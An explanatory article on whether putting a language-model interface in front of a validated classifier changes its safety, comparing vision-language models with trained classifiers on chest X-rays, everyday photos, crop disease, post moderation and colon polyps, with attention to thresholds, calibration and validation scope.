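# Does adding a language interface to a validated classifier make it less safe?

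## What validation covers and four ways to add a language interface

A dedicated classifier is a model trained to sort inputs into a fixed set of categories for one defined task, such as separating chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung from those that do not. A company that wants to sell one as a medical device must validate it, which means providing evidence that it performs as required for a stated use, population, input and user. Since early 2023, researchers have been putting language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, between classifiers and the people who use them. A language model may collect the classifier's inputs, explain its result, decide when to run it, or replace it. Whether the combination is as safe as the classifier alone depends on what the original tests covered and which of these jobs the language model does.

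### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier for chest X-rays computes a score for each condition, usually between 0 and 1, and the software flags every scan whose score reaches a threshold. Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurate these flags are. Sensitivity is the share of scans with the condition that the software flags, and specificity is the share of scans without the condition that it leaves unflagged.

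The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical devices for sale and publishes a summary of each maker's evidence. In the summary for VUNO's chest X-ray tool (FDA, 2024), the company reported a test on 242 scans with a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which makes it collapse) and 474 without. The tool flagged 231 of the 242 scans with the condition and missed 11, a sensitivity of 95.45%. It correctly left 457 of the other 474 unflagged and wrongly flagged 17, a specificity of 96.41%. A third of the scans in this test showed a pneumothorax. In a hospital where only 2 in 100 do, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 19 true alarms and 35 false ones per 1,000 scans. Telling every flagged patient "you have a collapsed lung" would then be wrong nearly two times in three, even though the classifier was performing as well as it did in the test.

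Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. The Australian company Annalise-AI reported results at several thresholds in the summary of its triage software that FDA (2025) published. For pneumothorax, a threshold of 0.20 gives a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 88.2%, while a threshold of 0.40 gives 90.7% and 96.7%. The threshold in use is called the operating point, and the right choice depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

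Calibration is a separate property. It is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 scans that score 0.30 will show the condition. According to *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a review of evidence for AI heart devices, a model can separate sick from healthy patients well and still produce poorly calibrated probabilities, or behave erratically at its operating point in a new setting. The published Annalise results cover ranking, sensitivity and specificity but not calibration, so a chatbot that turned a score of 0.34 into "a 34% chance" would be making a claim that those results don't support.

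### What a validation fixes

Test results apply to the conditions of the test. Under the UK government guidance *Crafting an intended purpose*, makers of medical software describe their product as a process, with its inputs, its outputs and the actions the user should take. The US summaries for chest X-ray tools are similarly specific. The table draws on the summaries for Annalise and VUNO and on the one the FDA published in May 2024 for SmartChest, a similar product from Milvue.

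| Fixed by the validation | In the cleared chest X-ray tools | With a language interface |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Moving suspicious scans up a reading queue | Possibly an answer to "is my lung all right?" |
| Population | Adults, from age 18 (SmartChest) or 22 (Annalise, VUNO) | Anyone who can open the chat |
| Input format | Digital chest X-rays from hospital equipment | Possibly a phone photograph or a typed description |
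| Software version | A "locked" algorithm: same input, same result (VUNO) | A second model, which another company may update |
| Display | Fixed labels and a notice against diagnostic use (SmartChest) | Free text that can differ between requests |
| User | Clinicians trained to read chest X-rays | Possibly patients or untrained staff |

An interface may change only some of the rows. A hospital could give the same radiologists a chat window for the same scans, which would change only the version and the display. Some changes can be easy to overlook. VUNO's tool accepts ordinary JPG files as well as the hospital imaging format, so a phone photo of an X-ray film on a light box would have a permitted file type. However, the company measured accuracy on scans from named makes of X-ray machine.

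The version row is the hardest to keep fixed. FDA's discussion paper *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that device makers often build on another company's general-purpose model, with little information about its training data or control over its changes. It also notes that slightly different phrasings of a request can produce different responses, and that nobody can test every conceivable input. Regulators' rules determine whether an existing clearance still applies after a device maker adds a language interface.

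### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is the input collector, in which a language model gathers the inputs and a fixed algorithm computes the result. Conversational insulin calculators work this way. An ordinary form has a box for a blood glucose reading. In a chat, a person with diabetes may write "210 earlier, about 160 now", and the language model has to pick the current value, attach the right unit and pass it on. If it passes 210, the formula will calculate correctly from the wrong number, and earlier testing of the formula can't reveal that error. The model could also confuse the units, and 10 mmol/L is the same reading as 180 mg/dL. However, the model can also pick up information that the form has no box for, such as that the person has just been running, and can question a reading that makes no sense.

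For the other arrangements, suppose a chest X-ray shows a small pneumothorax. The classifier scores it 0.34, above the hospital's threshold of 0.30, so the scan is positive. On an ordinary display, a flag appears in the radiologist's worklist.

A result explainer puts this fixed result into words. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *ChatCAD*, built an early one for chest X-rays that translated classifier scores into text and asked a language model to write the report. When they supplied raw scores, the model tended to copy the numbers into reports, which radiologists seldom do, so they tried describing the scores in words. One scheme has four grades: "No sign" below 0.2, "Small possibility" from 0.2, "Likely" from 0.5 and "Definitely" from 0.9. Another lists only the diseases that score above 0.5 and otherwise reports "No Finding". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatCAD+*, kept the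 four grades as their recommended setting.

Either scheme would change the hospital's positive result for the scan at 0.34, one to a "small possibility" and the other to "No Finding", before the language model writes anything. The researchers chose these cut-offs for their own classifier, where they may have been reasonable. The danger arises when one team chooses the wording and another chooses the operating point. For example, Annalise's figures for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) show a sensitivity of 96.7% at a threshold of 0.38 and 87.6% at 0.50. A rule that reported every score under 0.50 as no finding would raise the number of missed effusions from 33 to 124 per 1,000 patients who have one, even with the classifier itself unchanged.

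The writing step can add errors. SmartChest labels an unflagged scan "CASE PROCESSED", and Milvue warns that this label does not rule out the condition. A language interface could easily reword the label as "no collapsed lung".

In the third arrangement, a tool-calling agent, the language model decides which other models to run and writes the answer from their outputs. For our X-ray, it must also decide whether to call the pneumothorax classifier, which image to send, how to read the result, and how much to trust it. The last decision matters most for the scan at 0.34. In MedRAX, a research agent for chest X-rays, the language model is told to rely on its own visual reasoning, use tools as complementary evidence and assess their outputs critically, according to *EATS* (2026). Under these instructions, the agent may overrule the classifier's positive result. Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues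 (2025) describe other possible errors in their review, *Agentic Systems in Radiology*. An agent may take a failed tool run to mean "no nodules", or confuse left and right. They argue that the usual ranking score is enough for a narrow pneumothorax detector but cannot measure an agent's planning and tool use.

A replacement model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. It reads the X-ray in place of the classifier and gives no score, such as 0.34, to compare with a threshold of 0.30. Testers can still measure sensitivity and specificity by counting how often its yes and no answers are right, but the hospital can't trade one for the other by adjusting a threshold unless the developer can extract a usable score. An error can occur at any step between the image and the sentence, and the old classifier's test results no longer describe any part of the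 system.

### Less safe than what?

A classifier with a language interface is commonly compared with one of three alternatives: the classifier with its ordinary display, a language model working alone, or no tool at all. It can be safer than one of these and less safe than another.

*Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes two of these comparisons possible. The team trained a mid-sized VLM to call up to six specialist chest X-ray models and combine their outputs. Across six test sets, average accuracy was 0.729 for the VLM alone, 0.747 for the best single specialist and 0.822 for the trained agent. The language layer helped in both comparisons, but some of the gain came from having six tools, because a majority vote among them, without a language model, reached 0.776.

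An agent limited to one tool was about four percentage points more accurate than the VLM alone, but no more accurate than the best single specialist. On the three test sets where Gan and colleagues tried this, the agent's accuracy was 0.703, while the VLM alone averaged 0.664 and the best specialist averaged 0.704. The gap between the VLM alone and the best specialist was much wider on F1, a score that gives no credit for correct negatives. Across all six test sets, the VLM alone scored 0.257 and the best specialist scored 0.510. Gan and colleagues tested research models on stored images, not cleared devices in a clinic, and they want prospective tests before anyone deploys such an agent.

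Much of the enthusiasm for agents comes from comparing them with a language model alone. Bluethgen and colleagues cite a study in which access to tools raised a language model's performance from 30% to 87%. This is strong evidence for giving tools to language models, but it doesn't show what happens to a validated tool when someone puts a language model in front of it.

Whether a tool is safer than no tool depends on who would otherwise read the scan. Annalise's software never lowers a scan's existing priority, and a radiologist also reads the unflagged scans, so a patient whose pneumothorax the software misses is roughly as safe as a patient in a hospital without it. If a chatbot tells that patient that the lung is fine and the patient goes home, the outcome may be worse than with no software. But for someone without access to a radiologist, a chat version that catches fewer cases than the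 hospital display might still be a large improvement.

### Two expectations

Those who expect harm argue that the interface adds unvalidated behaviour. Even if the classifier's own error rate does not change, each added step can lose information, and what matters to the patient is end-to-end performance, meaning the accuracy of what the user finally receives. Bluethgen and colleagues describe how this could happen as agents pass text to one another. A radiologist reports a 12 mm "part-solid ground-glass nodule", which calls for another scan in three to six months. One agent shortens this to "ground-glass nodule", which calls for a scan in six to twelve months. A second agent writes "pulmonary opacity", from which no clear recommendation follows. FDA raised a different concern, that a generative product can drift outside its intended use. For example, a tool meant to summarize a consultation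 might insert a diagnosis that the doctor never raised.

The opposite expectation is that the interface fixes weaknesses of a classifier used alone. A classifier uses only the image, so it can't take into account that a catheter was inserted yesterday. Patients can also find its output confusing, and Wang and colleagues built ChatCAD partly so that patients could ask what a term like "airspace consolidation" meant. Their combined system was also better at detecting disease than the best automatic report writer they tested, with an average F1 of 0.605 against 0.441 on 300 cases. However, they published no result for the classifier alone, which a hospital already using one would need for comparison. Bluethgen and colleagues sketch one assistant that would flag when a dictated report omits a newly placed line, and another that would catch a mix-up of left and right.

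These assistants were proposals, and agents had not entered radiology practice when the review appeared. An interface may help most with misuse, since it can ask the patient's age or explain why a side view is unsuitable. But SmartChest already uses a fixed rule, without a language model, to return "NOT PROCESSED" for side views and excluded ages. A fair test would therefore count only the additional misuse that the interface catches.

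## Everyday photographs, crop disease and moderated text: language models against trained classifiers

When a VLM replaces a classifier outright, the first check is whether it is as accurate. Photographs of flowers, cars and household objects are a good starting point because large public test sets exist and researchers can test the image model from many VLMs on its own.

### Ten VLMs and the encoders inside them

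A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers describing its contents. A small network called a projector converts these numbers into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. The encoder often comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP can also classify by itself. It compares a photo with captions such as "a photo of a guinea pig" and "a photo of a hamster" and picks the closest match. It needs no training on the particular categories, so it is more general than a dedicated classifier.

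*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) compared ten VLMs with two encoders of this kind, CLIP-L and EVA-G. Four of the VLMs were from the LLaVA family, which uses CLIP-L, three were from the BLIP family, which uses EVA-G, and three were commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The test sets were ImageNet (50,000 test photos in 1,000 categories), Flowers102 (102 kinds of flower), StanfordCars (196 car models) and Caltech101 (101 kinds of object). An answer counted as correct if it contained the right name. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the VLMs and both encoders.

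| Model | ImageNet | Flowers102 | StanfordCars | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA1.5-7B | 22.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 62.1 |
| CLIP-L (LLaVA's encoder) | 74.8 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.6 | 79.9 | 58.2 | 94.2 |
| EVA-G | 79.2 | 81.0 | 90.2 | 97.9 |

The models chose from a list of category names, but LLaVA answered an open question on ImageNet because the 1,000 names did not fit into its prompt. LLaVA named almost none of the cars correctly, although its own encoder identified the right car model out of 196 more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did much better than LLaVA and beat CLIP-L on flowers, but it scored lower than EVA-G on all four datasets.

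These VLMs are now obsolete, but the team's search for the cause is still useful. They first reworded the prompt, which moved LLaVA's ImageNet score by only about three points. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score on flowers from 10.2% to 18.1%. Shortening the list of candidates helped more. LLaVA trailed CLIP-L on ImageNet by 46 points with 100 candidates and by 6 points with two, though with two it still made about 24 times as many errors as CLIP-L.

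They also changed the decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. They computed the probability LLaVA gave to each category name and chose the most probable name, instead of letting the model write freely. This raised its ImageNet accuracy to 35.3%. Also correcting for names that the model scores highly whatever the picture shows raised it to 47.6%, still far below CLIP-L.

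A VLM can learn categories well by predicting the next piece of text, so this training objective seems unlikely to explain weak classification. After the team trained only LLaVA's projector on ImageNet photos, with the labels written as text, LLaVA scored 85.7%. CLIP-L with a classification layer trained on ImageNet scored 85.2%. On the other three datasets, the two models scored within about a point of each other.

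The remaining explanation was the training data. LLaVA's training data are public, so the team could count how often each ImageNet category appeared in them. LLaVA's accuracy was 82.7% on categories with more than 10,000 appearances and 3.0% on those with fewer than 10, while CLIP-L's accuracy showed no such pattern. Training on captions that happened to name the flower or car gave 92.0% accuracy on flowers and 85.4% on cars, so the training examples did not need to be written as classification exercises.

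So labelled examples from the same categories closed the gap, and a dedicated classifier needs those too. A developer who fine-tunes a VLM this way has in effect trained a new classifier and has to validate it as one.

### How information in the encoder can miss the answer

Suppose the photo shows a guinea pig. The encoder produces different numbers than it would for a hamster, and the projector passes them to the language model, whose successive layers mix them with the words of the question. At the point where the answer begins, the model has one long list of numbers, which its output layer converts into a score for every word fragment in the vocabulary. The fragment with the highest score usually starts the answer.

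For the VLM to answer correctly, its final numbers for guinea pigs must differ from those for hamsters in the direction that raises the score of "guinea". If training seldom paired pictures of guinea pigs with that word, the difference can reach the last layer and still have little effect on the text.

Researchers can check whether a model holds information that its answers don't reflect by training a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal numbers. When Zhang and colleagues attached a probe to LLaVA's last layer, it identified 77.1% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 47.6% for the best answers they could get from LLaVA itself. CLIP-L with a trained layer reached 85.2%, so some information is lost before LLaVA's last layer, but more is lost when LLaVA produces its answer. *Sophon* (2026) reports the same pattern for telling left from right. In four open VLMs, probes could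 identify the correct side at the position where the answer begins, but the written answers were no better than chance.

A model can also represent the correct answer internally and still give a more familiar one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes tests with pictures that contradict expectations, as a photo of a five-legged dog would. In 62.5% of the cases where the larger of two Qwen models gave the familiar count instead of the true one, a probe at an intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%, before the familiar count became dominant in later layers. The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, found that misleading language overrides visual evidence more easily than changes to the image do. This is a particular risk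 in a chat, where people tend to include their own guess in the question ("is this rust?").

Probe results need caution because a probe learns from its own labelled examples and can find information that the VLM never uses. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that probes can overstate how far an answer depends on the picture unless researchers repeat the test with the picture removed. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) argues that the language model's layers can make up for poor features from the encoder, so the language model isn't always the weaker component.

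*CARPE* (Lee, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared three vision-language models (VLMs) with their base vision models on four image sets. The VLMs' written answers were much less accurate than the base models' classifications, but probes on the VLMs' final layer recovered most of the difference. Fine-tuning LLaVA on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 26.4% to 78.0%, but the improvement did not extend to categories outside the training set. Accuracy on flowers stayed at 6.7%, and accuracy on dishes of food fell from 29.5% to 22.9%. Scores on general visual questions also fell.

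Their own system, CARPE, feeds the encoder's raw features back in near the end of the language model and learns how much weight to give them for each kind of question. It reached 73.4% on ImageNet without losing accuracy on the other sets, and average accuracy over four sets rose from 29.5% to 45.4%. However, it was still less accurate than the CLIP encoder, and its 15.4% on flowers is far below the 76.0% that CLIP-L scored in the 2024 tests. Test results for an encoder therefore can't replace tests of a VLM built on it.

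### Newer models

The gap has narrowed for some VLMs. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, tested 15 of them on questions with five similar options. Qwen2-VL came within 4.6 points of its encoder, while Molmo scored 68.4%, against 86.7% for its encoder. Scores on general visual questions were a poor guide to how well a VLM could tell similar categories apart. Two VLMs with nearly equal general scores differed by 19 points on that task.

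Part of the gap came from faulty test labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 ImageNet photos because many original labels were wrong or named only one of several objects. On the old labels, GPT-4o scored 76.4% and EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, scored 90.1%. On the new labels, GPT-4o rose to 82.4% and EVA-02 stayed at 90.0%, which cut the gap from about 14 points to 8. Where a photo's single new label contradicted the old one, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%, apparently because EVA-02 had learned some of the dataset's mistakes.

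Kisel and colleagues also found that 5.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 10.5% of Qwen3-VL's named something outside the 1,000 categories, even though the prompt listed them all and told the model to choose one. A dedicated classifier can't make this kind of error. Their results also show that multiple-choice scores can overstate how well a model chooses from the full list. On a sample of 625 photos with the old labels, GPT-4o was right 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random, 90.7% when they were easy to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose from the full list.

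More recent commercial models still trailed trained classifiers by a wide margin on farm images. *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?* (Ranario and Earles, 2025) compared them on 26 collections of photos showing plant diseases, pests and weeds. YOLO11, an image classifier trained separately on each collection, averaged 97.8%. When choosing from a list of categories, Gemini-3 Pro averaged 61.8% and GPT-5 54.0%.

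Without a list, both fell to about 21%, below the 33% that a program would score by always naming the most common category. Some of these answers were right but used another name for the disease, and Gemini-3 Pro's score rose to about 30% when a second language model judged whether the meanings matched. A grower who sends a chatbot a photo and asks what is wrong with the plant also gives it no list, so an app that gives the VLM a list of likely local diseases should do better than the chatbot alone. Adding five labelled photos to the prompt also raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 13% to 42% on questions without a list.

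The comparison favours the trained classifiers because they learned from the same collections that supplied the test photos. Ranario and Earles note that such classifiers often fail in new places, but they did not test YOLO11 or the VLMs on an unfamiliar farm. A wildlife comparison may have the same bias. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared open VLMs with BioCLIP-2, a specialist model for naming species. At the level of class, such as bird or mammal, the VLM score was 0.731 and BioCLIP-2's was 0.874. For the full scientific name, the scores were 0.269 and 0.544. The test photos came from the TreeOfLife-200M collection, which is closely linked to BioCLIP-2, so the model may have trained on some of them.

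Yu and colleagues, whose 2026 tests included GPT-5.4, also concluded that VLMs lag behind models tailored to fine distinctions. Newer commercial models have been released since then, so the current size of the gap is uncertain. On these results, though, a developer who replaces a well-trained classifier with a general VLM should expect to lose accuracy until a test on the actual task shows otherwise.

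### Apple leaves and misplaced confidence

A developer could try to make up the loss by combining several models. In *Agentic AI with Orchestrator-Agent Trust*, Roumeliotis, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) did this with 800 photos of apple leaves that were healthy or had black rot, rust or scab. Two VLMs, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-VL, each gave a diagnosis, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each photo. A third model, o3-mini, acted as orchestrator and chose the final diagnosis from what the VLMs had written, without receiving the photo itself. The table shows accuracy in percent on 160 test photos.

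| Set-up | Qwen-2.5-VL | GPT-4o | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on apple leaves | 45.0 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| VLMs fine-tuned on 512 labelled photos | 95.6 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| No fine-tuning, but calibration data and similar photos | 73.1 | 87.5 | 85.6 |

Fine-tuning on a few hundred photos turned two poor classifiers into very good ones, in line with the 2024 finding about data. In all three set-ups, however, the orchestrator classified fewer photos correctly than GPT-4o did alone, by 14, 1 and 3 photos respectively.

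Bad calibration probably caused the first of these losses. Without fine-tuning, Qwen's stated confidence averaged 94%, but it was right only 45% of the time. GPT-4o's averaged 87%, and it was right 57% of the time. Qwen's confidence was also almost the same whether its answer was right or wrong. An orchestrator that has no access to the leaf image and selects the more confident answer will often select the one from the worse model. Even after fine-tuning, the orchestrator could not detect cases where both VLMs confidently agreed on the same wrong diagnosis.

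In the last set-up, the team first measured how reliable each VLM's confidence was. On the 512 training photos, GPT-4o made 213 high-confidence errors and Qwen made 260, so the orchestrator gave GPT-4o more weight. When trust in an answer was low, the system used CLIP to find similar photos with known diagnoses and asked the VLMs to reconsider. The orchestrator's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 85.6%, a gain about three-quarters as large as the gain from fine-tuning.

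Most of this gain probably came from the similar photos rather than the orchestrator's choices, because GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by almost 31 points before the orchestrator chose. The two disagreed on 36 photos, and the orchestrator was right on 16 of them. On reconsidering, Qwen also changed 22 correct diagnoses and GPT-4o changed 3. The method avoids fine-tuning but still needs labelled photos to measure calibration and to serve as examples.

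### Moderating posts under a written policy

Language models do better when the categories depend on a written policy. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand according to the social network's rules. They then gave several VLMs the posts and a policy of about 3,000 words. They compared the VLMs with Bluesky's own moderation system, which combines automated labels with human moderators, and with Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to classify unsafe content.

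Of 1,000 random posts, 27 broke the rules. Bluesky's system caught about 3 of them and raised no false alarms. Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts. Gemini's F1 was 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's system, but at that rate it would wrongly flag about 15,000 posts per million.

Llama Guard had an F1 of only 0.14, while the ordinary Llama model it derives from scored 0.44. Llama Guard was trained to check chatbot prompts and replies against a preset list of harms, and adding Bluesky's full policy to its prompt did not close the gap. These results are strong evidence against using a fine-tuned classifier outside its original task. The study didn't include a classifier trained on Bluesky's own rules, so it doesn't show how well one would do.

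A trained text classifier can still be the better choice when the categories are fixed. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares prompted GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 with fine-tuned classifiers from the BERT family, which are small language models by current standards. On DBPedia, a test of sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, neither prompted model beat the best classifier, even with worked examples in the prompt. The prompted models cost between $463 and $2,702 per million requests, and the classifiers cost between $7 and $11. But GPT-4o was faster than BERT on one test set, typically responding in 345 milliseconds compared with BERT's 480.

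In the Bluesky study, moderation with Gemini 3.5 cost roughly $6.50 to $12 per thousand posts, and cost more when the prompt included more of the policy. An open model, Gemma 4, had a lower F1 of 0.52 but could run on the platform's own machines, processing about 49 posts with images a minute. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, and checking all of them in that time at that speed would take around 50 copies running continuously. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark with changing rules, suggests using mid-sized models for routine posts and the most expensive ones for the rest.

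A prompted model lets a platform add a category or change a rule without collecting new training examples. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) reports that looking up the relevant rules for each post raised accuracy from 46.7% to 82.1% on a moderation task with 94 detailed categories. False alarms on harmless posts rose from 6.4% to 7.1%.

Decisions were fairly consistent, but they depended on the model and the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave a post the same label under the same policy, though Qwen often passed posts that Gemma called rude. When the team changed how much of the policy a model received, 95–96% of its decisions stayed the same. The 4–5% that changed matters because only 2.7% of random posts break the rules, and adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged. A platform can rewrite its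 policy in an afternoon, but it then has to measure misses and false alarms again for the new prompt.

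## Medical images: vision-language models against trained classifiers

Medical images are expensive to label because a specialist or a laboratory test has to supply each answer. A vision-language model (VLM) that could read them zero-shot, without training on examples of the task, would save a hospital that work. Whether it could match a trained classifier depends on the task and sometimes on the classification threshold.

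### Finding a polyp and naming its type

A polyp is a growth on the lining of the bowel. Some kinds can turn into cancer and others rarely do, so a doctor performing a colonoscopy has to find each polyp and judge what kind it is. *Vision Language Models versus Machine Learning Models Performance on Polyp Detection* (Khalafi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both tasks, using 2,258 still images from 428 patients at two Iranian clinics. Half of the images showed a polyp. The researchers trained ResNet50, a convolutional neural network (CNN, the standard kind of image classifier), on most of the images and tested it on the rest. The vision-language models (VLMs) received only written instructions.

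In the first version of their study, Khalafi and colleagues compared 11 approaches, querying the VLMs between April and June 2024. The later version, in *Scientific Reports*, compared 15, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The classification score is an average over six polyp types, weighted toward the more common types.

| Model | Detecting a polyp | Classifying its type |
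|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained on these images | 91.4 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 91.2 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4 (tested 2024) | 81.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus (tested 2024) | 66.4 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (tested 2024) | 19.4 | 6.2 |

The larger GPT-4.1 reached 92.0% on detection, so the best VLMs matched ResNet50 at finding polyps without any training on the clinics' images. But the best VLM was almost 20 points behind ResNet50 at classification.

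A polyp is usually visible in the image as a raised or discoloured patch, but its type is much harder to see. Pathologists determined the type by examining the glands and cells in thin, stained slices of the removed tissue under a microscope, and a surface photo contains only indirect clues to what they found. ResNet50 could learn those clues from 948 labelled polyps. A VLM would have had to learn them in its general training, where photos that come with the words "tubulovillous adenoma" are probably scarce.

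The gap looks worse when the scores are split by polyp type. In the first version of the study, 121 of the 180 test polyps were tubular adenomas, the most common type. GPT-4 scored 58% on these and 0% on four of the other five types. ResNet50 scored 85% on tubular adenomas and between 25% and 71% on the others. Labeling every polyp in this test set a tubular adenoma would give a weighted F1 of about 54%, almost the same as GPT-4.1-mini's. The scores for rare types are rough, though, since the test set had only six villous adenomas.

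This task is also hard for trained classifiers. In *Optical diagnosis in still images of colorectal polyps*, another ResNet50 correctly identified 85% of adenomas and similar growths but only 46% of harmless polyps. More data seems to help. *Deep Learning Empowers Endoscopic Detection and Polyps Classification* describes a system built from about 256,000 images, which classified polyps from three hospitals with an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ResNet50 in the Iranian study was trained on fewer than a thousand polyps, so the best dedicated software probably performs better.

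However, ResNet50's advantage may be partly limited to the dataset it was trained on. When Khalafi and colleagues tested the models on 75 images from outside that dataset, ResNet50's performance fell substantially, while some VLMs were more stable. A hospital that buys a classifier instead of training its own could see a similar drop, because its equipment and patients differ from those in the training data. Seventy-five images are too few to show which approach would work better there, but the result is a reason to compare them at the hospital itself.

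The VLMs' scores also depended on the prompt. On images the team set aside for choosing a prompt, GPT-4's classification F1 was 12.6% with a plain question and 54.8% with a prompt that addressed it as an expert gastroenterologist and listed the possible answers. Its F1 fell to 41.2% in the main test. Gemini 1.5 Pro's detection score fell from 73.1% on the set-aside images to 19.4% in the main test. A developer who chooses a prompt using one set of images therefore needs a new set to find out how well it works.

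### Moving the threshold

A badly placed threshold can make a good model look poor. *Does Bigger Mean Better?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in BiomedCLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical papers. Like CLIP, it scores how well a description fits an image and doesn't write text. The team compared it with a very small CNN they had trained on chest X-rays, testing separately for pneumonia and tuberculosis.

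For each diagnosis, they wrote five descriptions, such as "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia", and averaged their numerical representations. By default, BiomedCLIP assigned each image the diagnosis whose average was closer, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. The team then tried thresholds between 0.02 and 0.98 on a separate set of labelled X-rays and kept the one with the highest F1. That threshold was 0.076 for pneumonia and 0.020 for tuberculosis.

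| Test | Model | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Trained CNN | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.931 |
| Pneumonia | BiomedCLIP, default threshold | 0.766 | 0.775 | 0.923 |
| Pneumonia | BiomedCLIP, tuned threshold | 0.854 | 0.884 | 0.923 |
| Tuberculosis | Trained CNN | 0.764 | 0.783 | 0.876 |
| Tuberculosis | BiomedCLIP, default threshold | 0.653 | 0.481 | 0.857 |
| Tuberculosis | BiomedCLIP, tuned threshold | 0.779 | 0.768 | 0.857 |

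Moving the threshold changed how many patients the model flagged but not how it ranked the images, so the AUC stayed the same. The tuberculosis test had 101 X-rays with the disease and 98 without, and the counts below are inferred from the published scores. At the default threshold, BiomedCLIP found 32 of the 101 cases and raised no false alarms. At the tuned threshold, it found 73 cases and raised 16 false alarms. The CNN found 85 and raised 31.

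This procedure, which Tong and colleagues call calibration, only moves the operating point. The scores remained badly calibrated. Of the 57 test X-rays that BiomedCLIP scored between 0.02 and 0.5 for tuberculosis, 41 showed the disease.

Tong and colleagues conclude that the tuned BiomedCLIP surpassed the CNN on pneumonia, but its F1 score was less than half a percentage point higher, and the team tuned only BiomedCLIP's threshold. The CNN had the higher AUC in both tests. It also had fewer than 300,000 parameters, compared with hundreds of millions in models of BiomedCLIP's type, and used images of only 64 by 64 pixels. BiomedCLIP came close without any training on these X-rays, though tuning its threshold required labelled ones, 524 for pneumonia and about 66 for tuberculosis. The tuberculosis threshold was the lowest value the team tried, so a lower one might have worked better.

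### When the answer is a word

If BiomedCLIP could answer only "tuberculosis" or "normal", as a chatbot might, a clinic would find only the 32 cases that the model detects by default. The other 41, which the lower threshold recovered, would get the same "normal" label as healthy patients, so the clinic could not tell them apart.

A written answer has an operating point too, but it comes from the training data and the wording of the question, not from anyone weighing missed cases against false alarms. A screening programme that follows up each positive with a cheap laboratory test would want to flag many more people than a clinic about to start months of treatment. If the model gives a score, each can set its own threshold, which a one-word answer doesn't allow. A hospital also can't sort its reading queue by urgency if all the positive scans carry the same label.

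Yes-or-no answers also make models harder to compare. An AUC calculated from such answers is just the average of sensitivity and specificity at one operating point. For BiomedCLIP's default answers on tuberculosis, this would be about 0.66, even though the underlying scores have an AUC of 0.857. Comparing a chatbot's one-point AUC with a classifier's full AUC can therefore make the chatbot look worse at telling patients apart than it is.

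A developer can recover a score in several ways. If the model's internal probabilities are available, the developer can compare those for "yes" and "no". Anyone can ask the same question twenty times and count the positive answers, though this costs twenty times as much and a confident model may give the same answer every time. Asking the model to state its confidence is easiest, but the apple-leaf tests showed that such numbers can mean little. Rewording the prompt to "mention even doubtful findings" may shift the balance, but only testing can show by how much. Each method creates a new score that needs its own threshold and validation.

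A developer can also keep a classifier inside the system. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRead, in which an image encoder locates suspicious regions and assigns them to 61 categories of finding. A language model then writes the report from these results. If the encoder gives a score for each finding, the developer can set and test 61 thresholds before the language model writes anything, but someone still has to check that the report matches the findings.

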